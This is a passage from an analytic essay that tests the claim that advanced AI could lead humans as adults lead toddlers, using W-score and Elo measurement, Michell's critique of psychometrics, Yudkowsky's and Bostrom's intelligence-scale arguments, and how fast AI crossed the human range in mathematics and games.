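The gap also depends on the edition of the test. *WJ-IV W_score functions*, an unsigned spreadsheet with formulas fitted to the norms of the 2014 Woodcock-Johnson, puts the average adult at 520 and the average five-year-old at 452, a gap of 68 points. On the older edition, the curve from McArdle and colleagues puts a five-year-old at about 473, only 45 points below the peak. A five-year-old is further from an adult on the newer test than a three-year-old is on the older one. The mix of tasks and the way the publishers combined and calibrated them are more likely explanations than a change in children, who didn't change that much between the two editions.

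Standard deviations don't solve this problem, because they are not a fixed unit either. In the spreadsheet's formulas, the standard deviation is 10.5 for adults and 14.4 for five-year-olds. The same gap between the average five-year-old and the average adult is therefore 6.4 adult standard deviations or 4.7 five-year-old standard deviations.

A bell curve that fits most adults well can be badly wrong far from the average, so turning a toddler's distance from adults in standard deviations into an IQ can be misleading. Judged against adults, an average three-year-old would have a deviation IQ of about −7. On a bell curve, fewer than one adult in a trillion would score that low, but some adults with profound intellectual disabilities do. Farmer and Thurm (2025) studied how the test results of people with such disabilities change over time. They found that most scores that compare a person with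 a norm group were unsuitable because of floor effects, in which a test can't distinguish between people at the bottom. Scores that estimate ability directly, such as W scores, were the most valid for following an individual's progress.

The single figure of seven standard deviations also conceals large differences between abilities. Applying the same calculation to separate growth curves from McArdle and colleagues gives the following gaps between age three and the peak for each ability:

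| Ability | Gap in W points | Standard deviation at the peak | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 112 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Processing speed | 98 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Reasoning with unfamiliar problems | 79 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Short-term memory | 70 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Storing and later retrieving information | 33 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Overall cognitive ability | 61 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

In W points, adults are further ahead of toddlers in vocabulary than in speed. In standard deviations, they are further ahead in speed, because adults differ from each other less in speed than in vocabulary. The overall gap in standard deviations is larger than the gap for most individual abilities, because adults differ less on an average of several abilities than on most single abilities. Someone who is ahead of other adults in one ability is often behind in another, which brings their averages closer together.

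Adding school subjects would make the gap larger again. LaForte and colleagues report that between the ages of two and ten, children gain roughly 50 to 110 W points on the cognitive tests but 120 to 220 on tests of reading, writing and number. It's unclear whether a comparison of intelligence should include school subjects. Leaving them out seems fairer to the toddler, who hasn't been to school, but much of an adult's practical advantage comes from having been taught things.

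Abilities also change during adulthood. The ability to store and retrieve information peaks at about 18 and vocabulary at about 36. McArdle and colleagues tested whether one growth curve could be rescaled to describe both reasoning and vocabulary, and it fitted much worse than two separate curves. People get better at nearly everything between the ages of three and 26, but the researchers concluded that a single general factor gives "an overly simplistic view" of how abilities change with age.

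### How the unit changes the comparison

Suppose that one ability is enough and that the Rasch model fits everyone, including the AI. Suppose also that a toddler is at −7, an adult at 0 and an AI at +10 in log-odds. The toddler's position is realistic, since 61 W points are about 6.7 units of log-odds. The adult is then 7 units above the toddler and 10 below the AI, so the toddler comparison is true by a modest margin.

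Now write the same model without logarithms. If A = e^θ is the person's ability and D = e^d is the item's difficulty, the formula becomes

P = A / (A + D).

The toddler's ability is now 0.0009, the adult's is 1 and the AI's is about 22,026. These numbers are also the odds of success on an item of difficulty 1. The odds of failure would work just as well, except that lower numbers would mean higher ability. The table shows all three versions for the same item.

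| Unit | Toddler | Adult | AI | Toddler to adult | Adult to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of success | −7 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Odds of success | 0.0009 | 1 | 22,026 | about 1 | 22,025 |
| Odds of failure | 1,097 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1,096 | about 1 |

Measured in odds of success, the AI's lead over the adult is about 22,000 times the adult's lead over the toddler. Measured in odds of failure, the AI's lead is only about a thousandth of the adult's. All three rows put the toddler, adult and AI in the same order and give the same predicted success rates on this item, which are 0.09% for the toddler, 50% for the adult and 99.995% for the AI, so no test result could show that one row is right and the others are wrong.

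McArdle and colleagues defend the W scale's use of log-odds by pointing out that a gain of 10 W points always turns a 50% chance of success into a 75% chance, whether the task is blending speech sounds in kindergarten or solving calculus problems at college. The scale of plain odds has a matching property, since tripling A also always turns a 50% chance into a 75% chance. Equal differences in log-odds are equal ratios in plain odds, so log-odds are a sensible choice but not the only possible one.

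W is not a ratio scale, although the spreadsheet of W-score formulas calls it one and compares it to temperature in kelvin. An adult at 520 scores 4% more than a ten-year-old at 500, but the 500 is arbitrary. If the publishers had set the average ten-year-old at 100, the adult would be at 120 and would score 20% more.

The toddler comparison still works as a claim about success rates. The toddler has a 0.09% chance of passing a task that the adult passes half the time, while the adult has only a 0.005% chance of passing a task that the AI passes half the time. The adult fails more often at the AI's level than the toddler does at the adult's, and this is true in every row of the table. This version of the comparison doesn't require a unit of intelligence, but it does assume that the AI fits the model, and it treats the two situations as alike only in how often the weaker party fails.

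### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

Binet doubted that his scale measured anything. He and Simon wrote in 1905 that intellectual qualities can't be laid on top of one another as lengths can, and that the scale instead gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for use in the United States, underlined this phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. The psychologist Joel Michell recounts this in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012), and interprets the phrase to mean that levels of intelligence have an order but differ from each other in kind.

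Michell calls such an attribute a heterogeneous order, and suggests that prison security may be an example. Suppose one prison is more secure than a second because its walls are higher, and the second is more secure than a third because its guards are better trained. The three prisons can be ranked, but it may make no sense to ask whether the walls or the training made the bigger difference. This can't happen with lengths, because any two lengths differ only in amount.

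He argues that mental abilities are like the prisons. If someone works through three mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, the knowledge and skill they need to get from the first to the second are different from what they need to get from the second to the third. If the ability consists of this knowledge and skill, the two steps don't have sizes to compare. This would be a worse problem for the toddler comparison than not knowing the right unit, because learning to talk and learning to reason about icebergs would be different achievements, with no size that an AI's lead could exceed.

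The Rasch model fits a lot of test data, but Michell argues that it could do so even if there were no underlying quantity. If each level of ability included all the skills of the levels below it, and people occasionally slipped up, their results could look much as the model predicts. He also objects to psychometricians treating errors as an index of distance. If a toddler passes an item 10% of the time and an adult passes it 90% of the time, the model puts them 40 W points apart. If the toddler then stopped making lucky guesses and the adult stopped making careless mistakes, so that the rates became 1% and 99%, the gap would grow to 84 points, although neither had learned anything. An AI that never got tired or bored could therefore get a high W score partly by making fewer slips on problems that people also know how to solve.

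The psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh had already replied to an earlier version of Michell's criticism in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They argued that models such as Rasch's can be used to test whether the measured attribute is a quantity, because they imply patterns that the data may not have. Researchers can't test this separately from the model's other assumptions, but hypotheses in other sciences are rarely testable on their own either.

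This seems a fair defence of psychometrics against the charge that it never tests its assumptions, but it helps less with comparing two gaps. A model can fail a test of fit, but all three rows of the table above would pass the same test. Good fit therefore can't show that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability.

Michell's stronger conclusion, that abilities are not quantities, is less secure because it treats an ability as the collection of skills that the test items require. Someone could reply that the skills are only the visible effects of an underlying quantity, just as ice, water and steam differ in kind although the temperatures at which they occur differ only in amount. Michell discusses this example and notes that physicists can explain what temperature is without referring to the states of water, whereas psychologists usually define an ability only by the behaviour it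 is supposed to cause. His objection leaves an underlying quantity unproven but doesn't rule one out.

Binet thought that for practical purposes his classification was "equivalent to a measure", and he was probably right for his own purposes, because deciding which children need extra help at school only requires ranking them. The toddler comparison is one of the few uses of intelligence tests that requires more than a ranking, because it compares the sizes of gaps.

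### Where young children do better

Adults score higher than toddlers on every ability in the table above, but in some experiments children learn something that adults miss. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes one that she ran with Christopher Lucas and others. Four- and five-year-olds and adults had to work out which blocks made a machine go. Either certain blocks worked individually, or the machine needed a combination of blocks.

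At the start, both age groups thought the combination rule was less likely. The researchers then showed some participants that single blocks made the machine go, and showed others that only a combination did. Everyone then saw evidence with new blocks that either rule could explain, and had to make the machine go themselves. When the earlier evidence had favoured the individual rule, children and adults did equally well. When it had favoured the combination rule, the children did substantially better, because they put the right combinations on the machine and the adults did not. The researchers found the same pattern with low-income children and adults in Peru, and with low-income children in the American Head Start preschool programme.

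Gopnik reports a similar result for how people explain behavior. Adults, especially in Western cultures, tend to assume that people's actions come from their personalities. Younger learners were better at using evidence for an explanation they had thought unlikely.

The adults plausibly did worse because of their experience. Most machines they had used respond to one switch at a time, so they needed more evidence to believe that this one responded to a combination. This caution probably saves them time in ordinary life. The children's advantage may be real but come from the same inexperience that puts them at a disadvantage almost everywhere else. These children were also a year or two older than Hinton's three-year-olds, so the result doesn't directly show that toddlers beat adults at anything.

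If three-year-olds share this advantage, then adults don't strictly dominate them, since inferring an unlikely rule from a little evidence is an ability too. But almost everyone would still say that adults are more intelligent than three-year-olds. So it would be inconsistent to deny that an AI was more intelligent than people just because people were still better at a few things. Young children's talent for working out strange machines doesn't give them much control over their parents, but people's remaining advantages would matter more if they helped people keep control of the AI.

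Young children may do better than adults on more tasks than test scores suggest, because of how test-makers choose items. Test-makers give an item a mental age by finding the age at which half of children pass it, which works only if children get better at the item as they grow up. A task that four-year-olds did better than adults would not fit on this scale, so tests built this way are much less likely to detect abilities that children lose than abilities they gain.

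## The line from the "village idiot" to Einstein

People who make the toddler comparison take a gap between two humans and put AI the same distance above us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks we overestimate the gaps between humans. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws intelligence along a horizontal line in two ways. The first shows the everyday view, with the "village idiot" at one end and Albert Einstein at the other. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein appear towards the left, with the two humans almost touching, and the line continues to the right.

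Bostrom used the same idea in *Superintelligence*. According to Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom thinks the village idiot and Einstein are probably closer together than Einstein and a superintelligence. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom replaced Einstein with the physicist Ed Witten and described AI moving along the line. He said AI would take many years of hard work to reach the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee and more still to reach the village idiot, and then "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten".

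People use the diagram to argue both that there is a lot of room above Einstein and that AI will cross the human range quickly. Neither claim implies the other. AI could take decades to get from the village idiot to Einstein and then go far beyond him, or it could cover that distance in a week and then stop improving.

Yudkowsky showed the diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at the Singularity Summit in 2006. Hofstadter disagreed with it, saying, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture, because he had grown up on science fiction about computers the size of planets, although he admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His essay doesn't give Hofstadter's reasons, but a simpler explanation is that Hofstadter was thinking about what Einstein could do, while Yudkowsky was thinking about how Einstein's brain was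 built.

### Brain design and performance

Yudkowsky argues mainly from anatomy that Einstein and the village idiot are close together. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ at most by minor genetic tweaks, so in what he calls "brain-design-distance" they are much closer to each other than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee. But chimpanzees have all three parts too, so the list doesn't show where the big gap is. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. This is weak evidence that they are close, since someone who can't read can't tell a nursery rhyme from a physics paper.

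Ancestry supports Bostrom better than brain size does. He says in his talk that about 250,000 generations have passed since humans and chimpanzees last had a common ancestor, and any two living people have a far more recent one. Healthy men's brains can range from about 1,050 to 1,500 cm³, and chimpanzees' from about 275 to 500 cm³. The largest and smallest of these human brains therefore differ by about 450 cm³, not much less than the 550 cm³ between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain.

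The spacing on the diagram also depends on whether we measure gaps as ratios or differences. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is typical for its body size, is roughly 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee's figure is five times the mouse's, and the human's is three times the chimpanzee's. If we subtract instead, the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is 2 and the gap between chimpanzee and human is 5. So it isn't clear which gap should be wider, even if we compare only relative brain size.

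The human range looks very different when measured by performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that this range is large compared with the range of ability below it. It cites a 1957 finding by the physicist William Shockley that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The people in these examples are mostly above average, so the full human range is presumably wider. AI Impacts also points out that AI took decades to get from weak to world-class play in several board games.

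These figures don't all measure ability in the same way. A score of zero in the Putnam competition doesn't mean zero mathematical ability, because the problems are too hard to distinguish between the students who can't solve any. Shockley's figures count output, and he had an explanation for why output varies so much. He listed eight things that a scientist has to do well to publish a paper, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop. If the effects multiply, someone who is 50% better at each of the eight will publish about 25 times as much:

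1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

This is how people can have similar abilities but achieve very different things. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler had collected evidence that abilities are similar. He found that for capacities with natural units, from running speed to memory span, the best person in a thousand was usually only two or three times as good as the worst. Yudkowsky and AI Impacts can therefore both be right. Einstein's brain may have differed only slightly from an ordinary one, and those differences may have been enough for him to develop general relativity.

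Yudkowsky replied to readers who preferred to measure performance that one can pick a scale to get any result. If we count how many times each mind has invented general relativity, Einstein scores one, while the village idiot and the mouse both score zero. He wants the line to represent whatever produces achievements, since Einstein would have achieved little if he had spent his life locked in an asylum. That is a good reason not to count achievements, but it doesn't justify using anatomy instead, because a warning about AI concerns what AI will be able to do.

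How fast AI will cross the human range depends on how much work it takes to turn an AI at the village idiot's level into one at Einstein's, which neither distance quite measures. AI Impacts gives a reason not to infer from the similarity of human brains that this would be easy. Every generation is born with new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so there will always be people whose brains work less well than they might, however hard it is to design a better brain. A car with a missing spark plug is almost identical to one that runs, but that doesn't make the engine easy to invent. AI Impacts' own example is a brain-dead person, who may have nearly the same brain architecture as a living one. Nobody would conclude from this that an AI at the brain-dead person's level needs only a small improvement to reach the living person's.

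The diagram also has a consequence for the toddler comparison. On the W scale, the average adult is about seven adult standard deviations ahead of the average three-year-old. If the bell curve held that far out, someone with an IQ of 160 would be equally far ahead of someone with an IQ of 55. Anyone who thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny should therefore think the gap between a toddler and an adult is tiny too, especially as toddlers also have human brains. An AI that led adults by as much as adults lead toddlers would then be only slightly to the right of Einstein. That is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky wants to make or Hinton's comparison suggests.

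### Chimpanzees and two-year-olds

On Yudkowsky's line, the chimpanzee is well to the left of any human. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave apes and children the same 16 tasks. The children were two and a half years old and came from a German city. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with humans.

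Ten of the tasks were about the physical world. In some of these, the participant had to keep track of a reward as it moved between hiding places, choose the larger of two quantities or use a stick to reach something. Six tasks were social, such as following someone's gaze, copying a solution that someone had demonstrated or working out from an experimenter's cues where a reward was. The average rates of correct answers were:

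| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | about 59% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task. Instead, they were level with the chimpanzees on physical tasks and far ahead on social ones. On the physical tasks, chimpanzees did better than children at adding quantities, using the stick and following a reward when its container changed places, while children were better at judging from a noise or a change in shape which hiding place held a reward.

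The tie on physical tasks is partly a result of the children's age. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal Science as saying that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. Older children would presumably have done better than the chimpanzees. The experiment shows that two groups can be level in one area while one is far ahead in another, but not that humans and chimpanzees are equally good with objects.

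It also doesn't show how large the social gap is. Herrmann and colleagues warn that the percentages themselves mean little, because guessing would succeed half the time on some tasks, a third of the time on others, and was no use on the rest. If every task were a choice between two cups, a participant who got 68% right would know the answer 36% of the time. With three cups, the figure would be 52%.

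Later researchers have questioned the comparison. The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue that such experiments confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing and testing conditions. Here, the children had a parent in the room and an experimenter of their own species, whereas the apes had an experimenter of another species, often behind a mesh panel. In 2012, Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the same tasks to baboons and macaques and found that they did about as well as the apes on most of them, despite their much smaller brains. Either brain size is a poor guide to these abilities or the tasks don't detect differences between animals well.

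Even so, the social result suggests how adults end up so far ahead of chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues think that children's early skill at learning from others lets them absorb what their culture already knows, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Bostrom argues in his talk that a small change in the brain gave humans their power over other animals, and infers that further changes to "the substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences too. But if the first change mattered because it let knowledge build up over generations, the next one might not have a comparable effect, unless it gave AI systems a better way to learn from each other.

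### Reasons to expect a lot of room above humans

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made an argument that people still use. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reproduces the passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than we can. Those could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave humans far behind.

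Good's definition assumes a machine that is already far ahead of us, so the argument is really about how much further it could go. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Bostrom expresses this as an equation, which Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, summarises in a reading-group post, *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

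Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that the AI does all the work itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence I, and that recalcitrance grows in proportion to Iᵏ. With suitable units,

dI/dt = I / Iᵏ = I¹⁻ᵏ.

If k is 0, improving the system never gets harder and intelligence grows exponentially. If k is 1, it grows by the same amount each year. If k is 2, it grows with the square root of time, so an AI that reached a given level after one year would reach double that level after four years in total. Good's argument shows that AI could contribute to its own improvement, but it does not determine k. The equation also assumes a unit for I, and nobody has one. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows at a steady rate, so whether there is an "explosion" can depend on whether we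 call I or its logarithm intelligence.

Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI might reach a limit because problems get exponentially more complex. Humans might be close to the same limit, which would explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. AI might then end up about as smart as people, but with faster access to knowledge. Bengio said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. He has since become one of the best-known people warning about superhuman AI.

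Other arguments don't depend on AI improving itself. In his talk, Bostrom compares the brain with computer hardware. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor operates billions of times a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, but in computers they can travel at up to the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

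At 100 metres a second, a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a light signal could cross a computer the size of a small country as quickly as a nerve signal crosses a brain. This is a good argument that human brains are nowhere near the physical limits on size and speed. We can infer less from it about thinking, because a transistor does far less when it switches than a neuron does when it combines thousands of inputs. An AI whose parts were ten million times as fast as neurons wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast.

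Digital systems also have advantages that come from being software. Engineers can copy a trained AI at little cost, while a human expert takes decades to train and can't be copied. Copies of a neural network can also pool what they learn by training on different data and then averaging the changes to their connection strengths. People have to share what they learn by talking, writing and demonstrating, which is much slower and loses a lot of information.

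These arguments support different kinds of superiority. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014) describes Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do things that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster.

Speed and number have natural units, so it makes sense to say that an AI is ten times as fast or that there are a thousand copies of it. Grace notes that it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor. This is a problem for the toddler comparison, because AI's measurable advantages are mostly in speed and number, whereas an adult's lead over a toddler is mostly in quality. Adults can do tasks, such as filling in a tax return, that a thousand three-year-olds couldn't do together.

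Bostrom answers that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. But speed can produce quality only in a mind that is able to improve. A three-year-old who thought a thousand times as fast as usual would get through twenty years of thinking in about a week. If the child could also learn and mature at that rate, it would have an adult's mind by the end of the week. Otherwise, it would still think like a three-year-old, only faster.

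Adding more researchers may also bring disappointing returns. A commenter on Grace's post compared several lists of important advances in science and technology and estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He attributes the fall to organisation, because a field can absorb only so many new papers. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thinks the problems themselves get harder. The first experiments on the material were fairly simple, but each later one in his own work was much harder than the last. If organisation is the bottleneck, AI systems that pool what they learn could get around it. If the easy discoveries have run out, AI systems would face the same difficulty as human scientists, although far more of them could work on it.

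### Does every strength have a cost?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2017 that superintelligence is impossible because a mind's strengths come with weaknesses. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such a creature, because an adaptation that helps in one environment usually hurts in another. Hoel thinks intelligence works the same way, so specialists will always beat a mind that tries to do everything.

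He takes inspiration from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which say that if an algorithm does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on others. Suppose a program has to predict the next symbol in a sequence of heads and tails, and every possible sequence is equally likely. After three heads in a row, half the possible sequences continue with heads and half with tails. So no method of prediction can be right more than half the time on average.

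The theorem does not rule out large gaps between minds in the real world. An adult is no better than a toddler when performance is averaged over every conceivable problem. Adults are better at the problems that come up, because the world has patterns and adults have learned many of them. An AI could be far ahead of us in the same way, and its compensating weaknesses could be on problems that nobody ever faces.

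Hoel's broader principle doesn't depend on the theorem, and *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to it. The essay attributes many of the limits on human intelligence to biology. A bigger brain uses more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances that signals travel, but ours are already close to the size at which they start firing at random. Evolution also selected people for surviving and reproducing in groups, which sometimes rewards being likeable more than being right. An engineer building an AI faces a different set of constraints.

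The essay also cites evidence from humans that strengths don't usually come at the expense of other strengths. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, and some savants have extraordinary abilities without any notable weakness. Where two ways of thinking do conflict, an AI might be able to switch between them to suit the task, whereas people have little control over this.

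The positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others, is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it looks, because people who differ in general health or education could still face them. Richer families often have both bigger houses and better cars, although each family has to choose how to spend its money. But the example also shows what is wrong with Hoel's conclusion, since one family's limited budget doesn't prevent another family from having ten times as much money.

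The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who also rejects the idea of a single scale, asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. They may be in some abilities, but AI has already passed the best humans in too many fields for this to be true in general. General-purpose models have also become better at many kinds of task at once since Hoel wrote. Hoel has acknowledged this progress but stands by his principle. Specialised chess programs still beat language models at chess, so he is right that generality involves a trade-off. But an AI could be dangerous without beating every specialist, as long as it was far enough ahead of people in the abilities that Hinton's argument depends on.

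### How fast general-purpose models crossed the human range

In a draft chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) predicted that AI might appear to make a sharp jump in intelligence just because people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale. On this view, the AI would be passing two points that are close together, without having sped up.

We can test this with release dates. Suppose that the village idiot and Einstein are a tenth as far apart as the chimpanzee and the village idiot, and that AI moves along the line at a steady pace. If OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, was at the chimpanzee's level and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had just reached the village idiot's, then AI should have reached Einstein's level about five months later, but it didn't. A few weeks after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky said in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eliezer Yudkowsky*,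 2023) that AI had already stayed in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had imagined.

This test is weak because neither model fits on the line. On a simulated bar exam, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 around the top tenth. A later reanalysis ranked GPT-4 lower, partly because the original comparison group included many people who had failed before, but the gap between the two consecutive models was still large. Yet GPT-4 couldn't make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the "village idiot" could probably do.

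Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison because models have passed both ends of the human range in it. In 2020, GPT-3 got only about 29% of two-digit multiplications right. By late 2026, general-purpose models were finding proofs that had eluded the best mathematicians. If we assume that models reached an ordinary adult's level around the time of GPT-4, they took about three and a half years to cover the rest of the human range.

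That is far longer than the "few moments" in Bostrom's talk, which he may not have meant literally. It fits what he calls a moderate transition, which takes months or years, better than a fast one, which takes minutes to days, although he was describing the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is also much shorter than the decades AI needed in chess. AI research had been going for nearly seventy years by 2023, so the last part took about a twentieth as long as the part before it. In mathematics, at least, Yudkowsky's picture of a long approach and a short crossing looks fairly accurate.

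A short crossing time doesn't show that the human range is narrow, because the effort going into AI was growing very quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computing power as training GPT-3. Suppose the computing power used for AI grows tenfold every two years. Then 90% of all the computing power ever used falls in the most recent two years. If AI crossed the human range in those two years, the crossing would take up a small part of AI's history measured in years but most of it measured in total computing power.

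One source of sudden progress that Bostrom expected had largely run out before models reached human level. He thought a human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading everything on the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't have done this already, while it was still less capable than people. That is roughly what happened. Developers trained language models on much of the web from early on, and the models gained from it gradually.

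The unevenness of AI's abilities may also have slowed its progress across the human range. An AI that is far behind people is useful mainly for what it does best, but its weaknesses matter more as it gets close to replacing them. Chimpanzees and humans share weak points, such as mental arithmetic, so evolution could get from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence without fixing them. AI systems have different weak points from humans, and developers may have to fix these one at a time.

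## Chess, Go and mathematics: fields where AI has passed the best humans or is passing them

Chess players have something that intelligence researchers lack, a scale on which beginners, champions and machines all have a place. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it around 1960, and chess federations still use it. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

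E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

The Elo formula is the Rasch model from intelligence testing, with an opponent in place of the test item. Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, if draws count as half-wins. The gap of 61 W points between an average three-year-old and an average 26-year-old corresponds to the same odds as a gap of about 1,160 Elo points.

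In April 2026 Magnus Carlsen had the highest official rating, 2840, according to ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (April 2026)* (2026). The world champion at the time, Gukesh Dommaraju, was tenth with 2748, so Carlsen is the better choice for the top of the human range. Beginners have no agreed rating, but 800 is a reasonable guess. Stockfish, usually the strongest engine (chess program), has a rating of roughly 3,650 on a list that volunteers compile from games between engines. Putting these numbers on one line gives:

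| Step | Gap in Elo points | Expected score of the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner to Carlsen | 2,040 | about 1 in 126,000 |
| Carlsen to Stockfish | 810 | about 1 in 107 |

On these figures, Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is only about 40% of Carlsen's lead over a beginner. But an ordinary player rated 1,200 is 1,640 points behind Carlsen and 2,450 behind Stockfish. Hinton's comparison is about how far AI will be ahead of "you", and it is already very far ahead of most people who play chess.

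The engine's rating is the least certain of the three. Elo's formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between engines and people can show how engine ratings compare with human ratings, and top players have hardly played any serious ones on equal terms since the mid-2000s. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's ten best players, by 5½ to ½. That score implies a lead of about 417 points, but six games are too few for a precise estimate. Newer engines have higher ratings mainly because they beat older engines.

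Even one person can have very different ratings in different pools of players. In early 2025 Carlsen's rating for fast games on the website Lichess was about 300 points above his official rating for slow ones. Draws also complicate ratings. The best engines draw with each other so often that testers start many games from positions that favor one side, to make a win more likely. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could have only a limited rating lead over Stockfish.

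### How long AI took to cross the human range

Grace (2015) estimates in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, as IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, and that backgammon took about two decades. Grace (2020) gives a figure of more than 30 years for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Go programs were better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in 2017.

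Computers took about as long to pass the best humans at draughts as at chess. Arthur Samuel wrote a program in the 1950s that learned to play, and in 1994 the Canadian program Chinook won the man-machine world title after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. In 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no player, however strong, can beat one that plays perfectly.

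Go and chess programs had more room to improve beyond the best humans. A new version of AlphaGo came out in October 2017 and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, gained in five months, after Go programs had taken more than 30 years to catch up with people. Chess engines have gained about 800 points since Deep Blue, but over nearly three decades.

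AI crossed the human range faster in some other tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* puts the time from better-than-average to unbeatable play at 18 years for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. It gives four years for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, from beginner level in 2013 to superhuman level in 2017. But here "beginner" means making about twice as many errors as humans and "superhuman" means making half as many. Wider thresholds, such as four times as many and a quarter as many, would give a longer crossing from the same history.

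Grace also suggests a reason why general AI might cross the range faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program's rating, while her very rough calculation for human brains gives about 300 points per doubling in size. An 800-point lead would therefore take 13 to 27 doublings of hardware, but fewer than three doublings of brain size. Grace calls each of the correlations behind the brain figure problematic. They come from comparing people whose brains differ in size by perhaps 10%, so nobody knows whether they would hold for a brain twice as large.

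### Giving a grandmaster a piece

Players can also measure a lead by giving odds, which means the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. The handicap that makes the game even shows how much material the difference in skill can make up for.

Ordinary engines are surprisingly bad at playing with a handicap. They choose moves as if the opponent would reply about as well as they would, so an engine that starts a knight down rates nearly every move as losing and doesn't favor moves that set traps. Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, got better results with a setting called contempt, which treats the opponent as weaker. They then trained networks for particular handicaps, and a forum thread, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, describes these networks as much stronger still.

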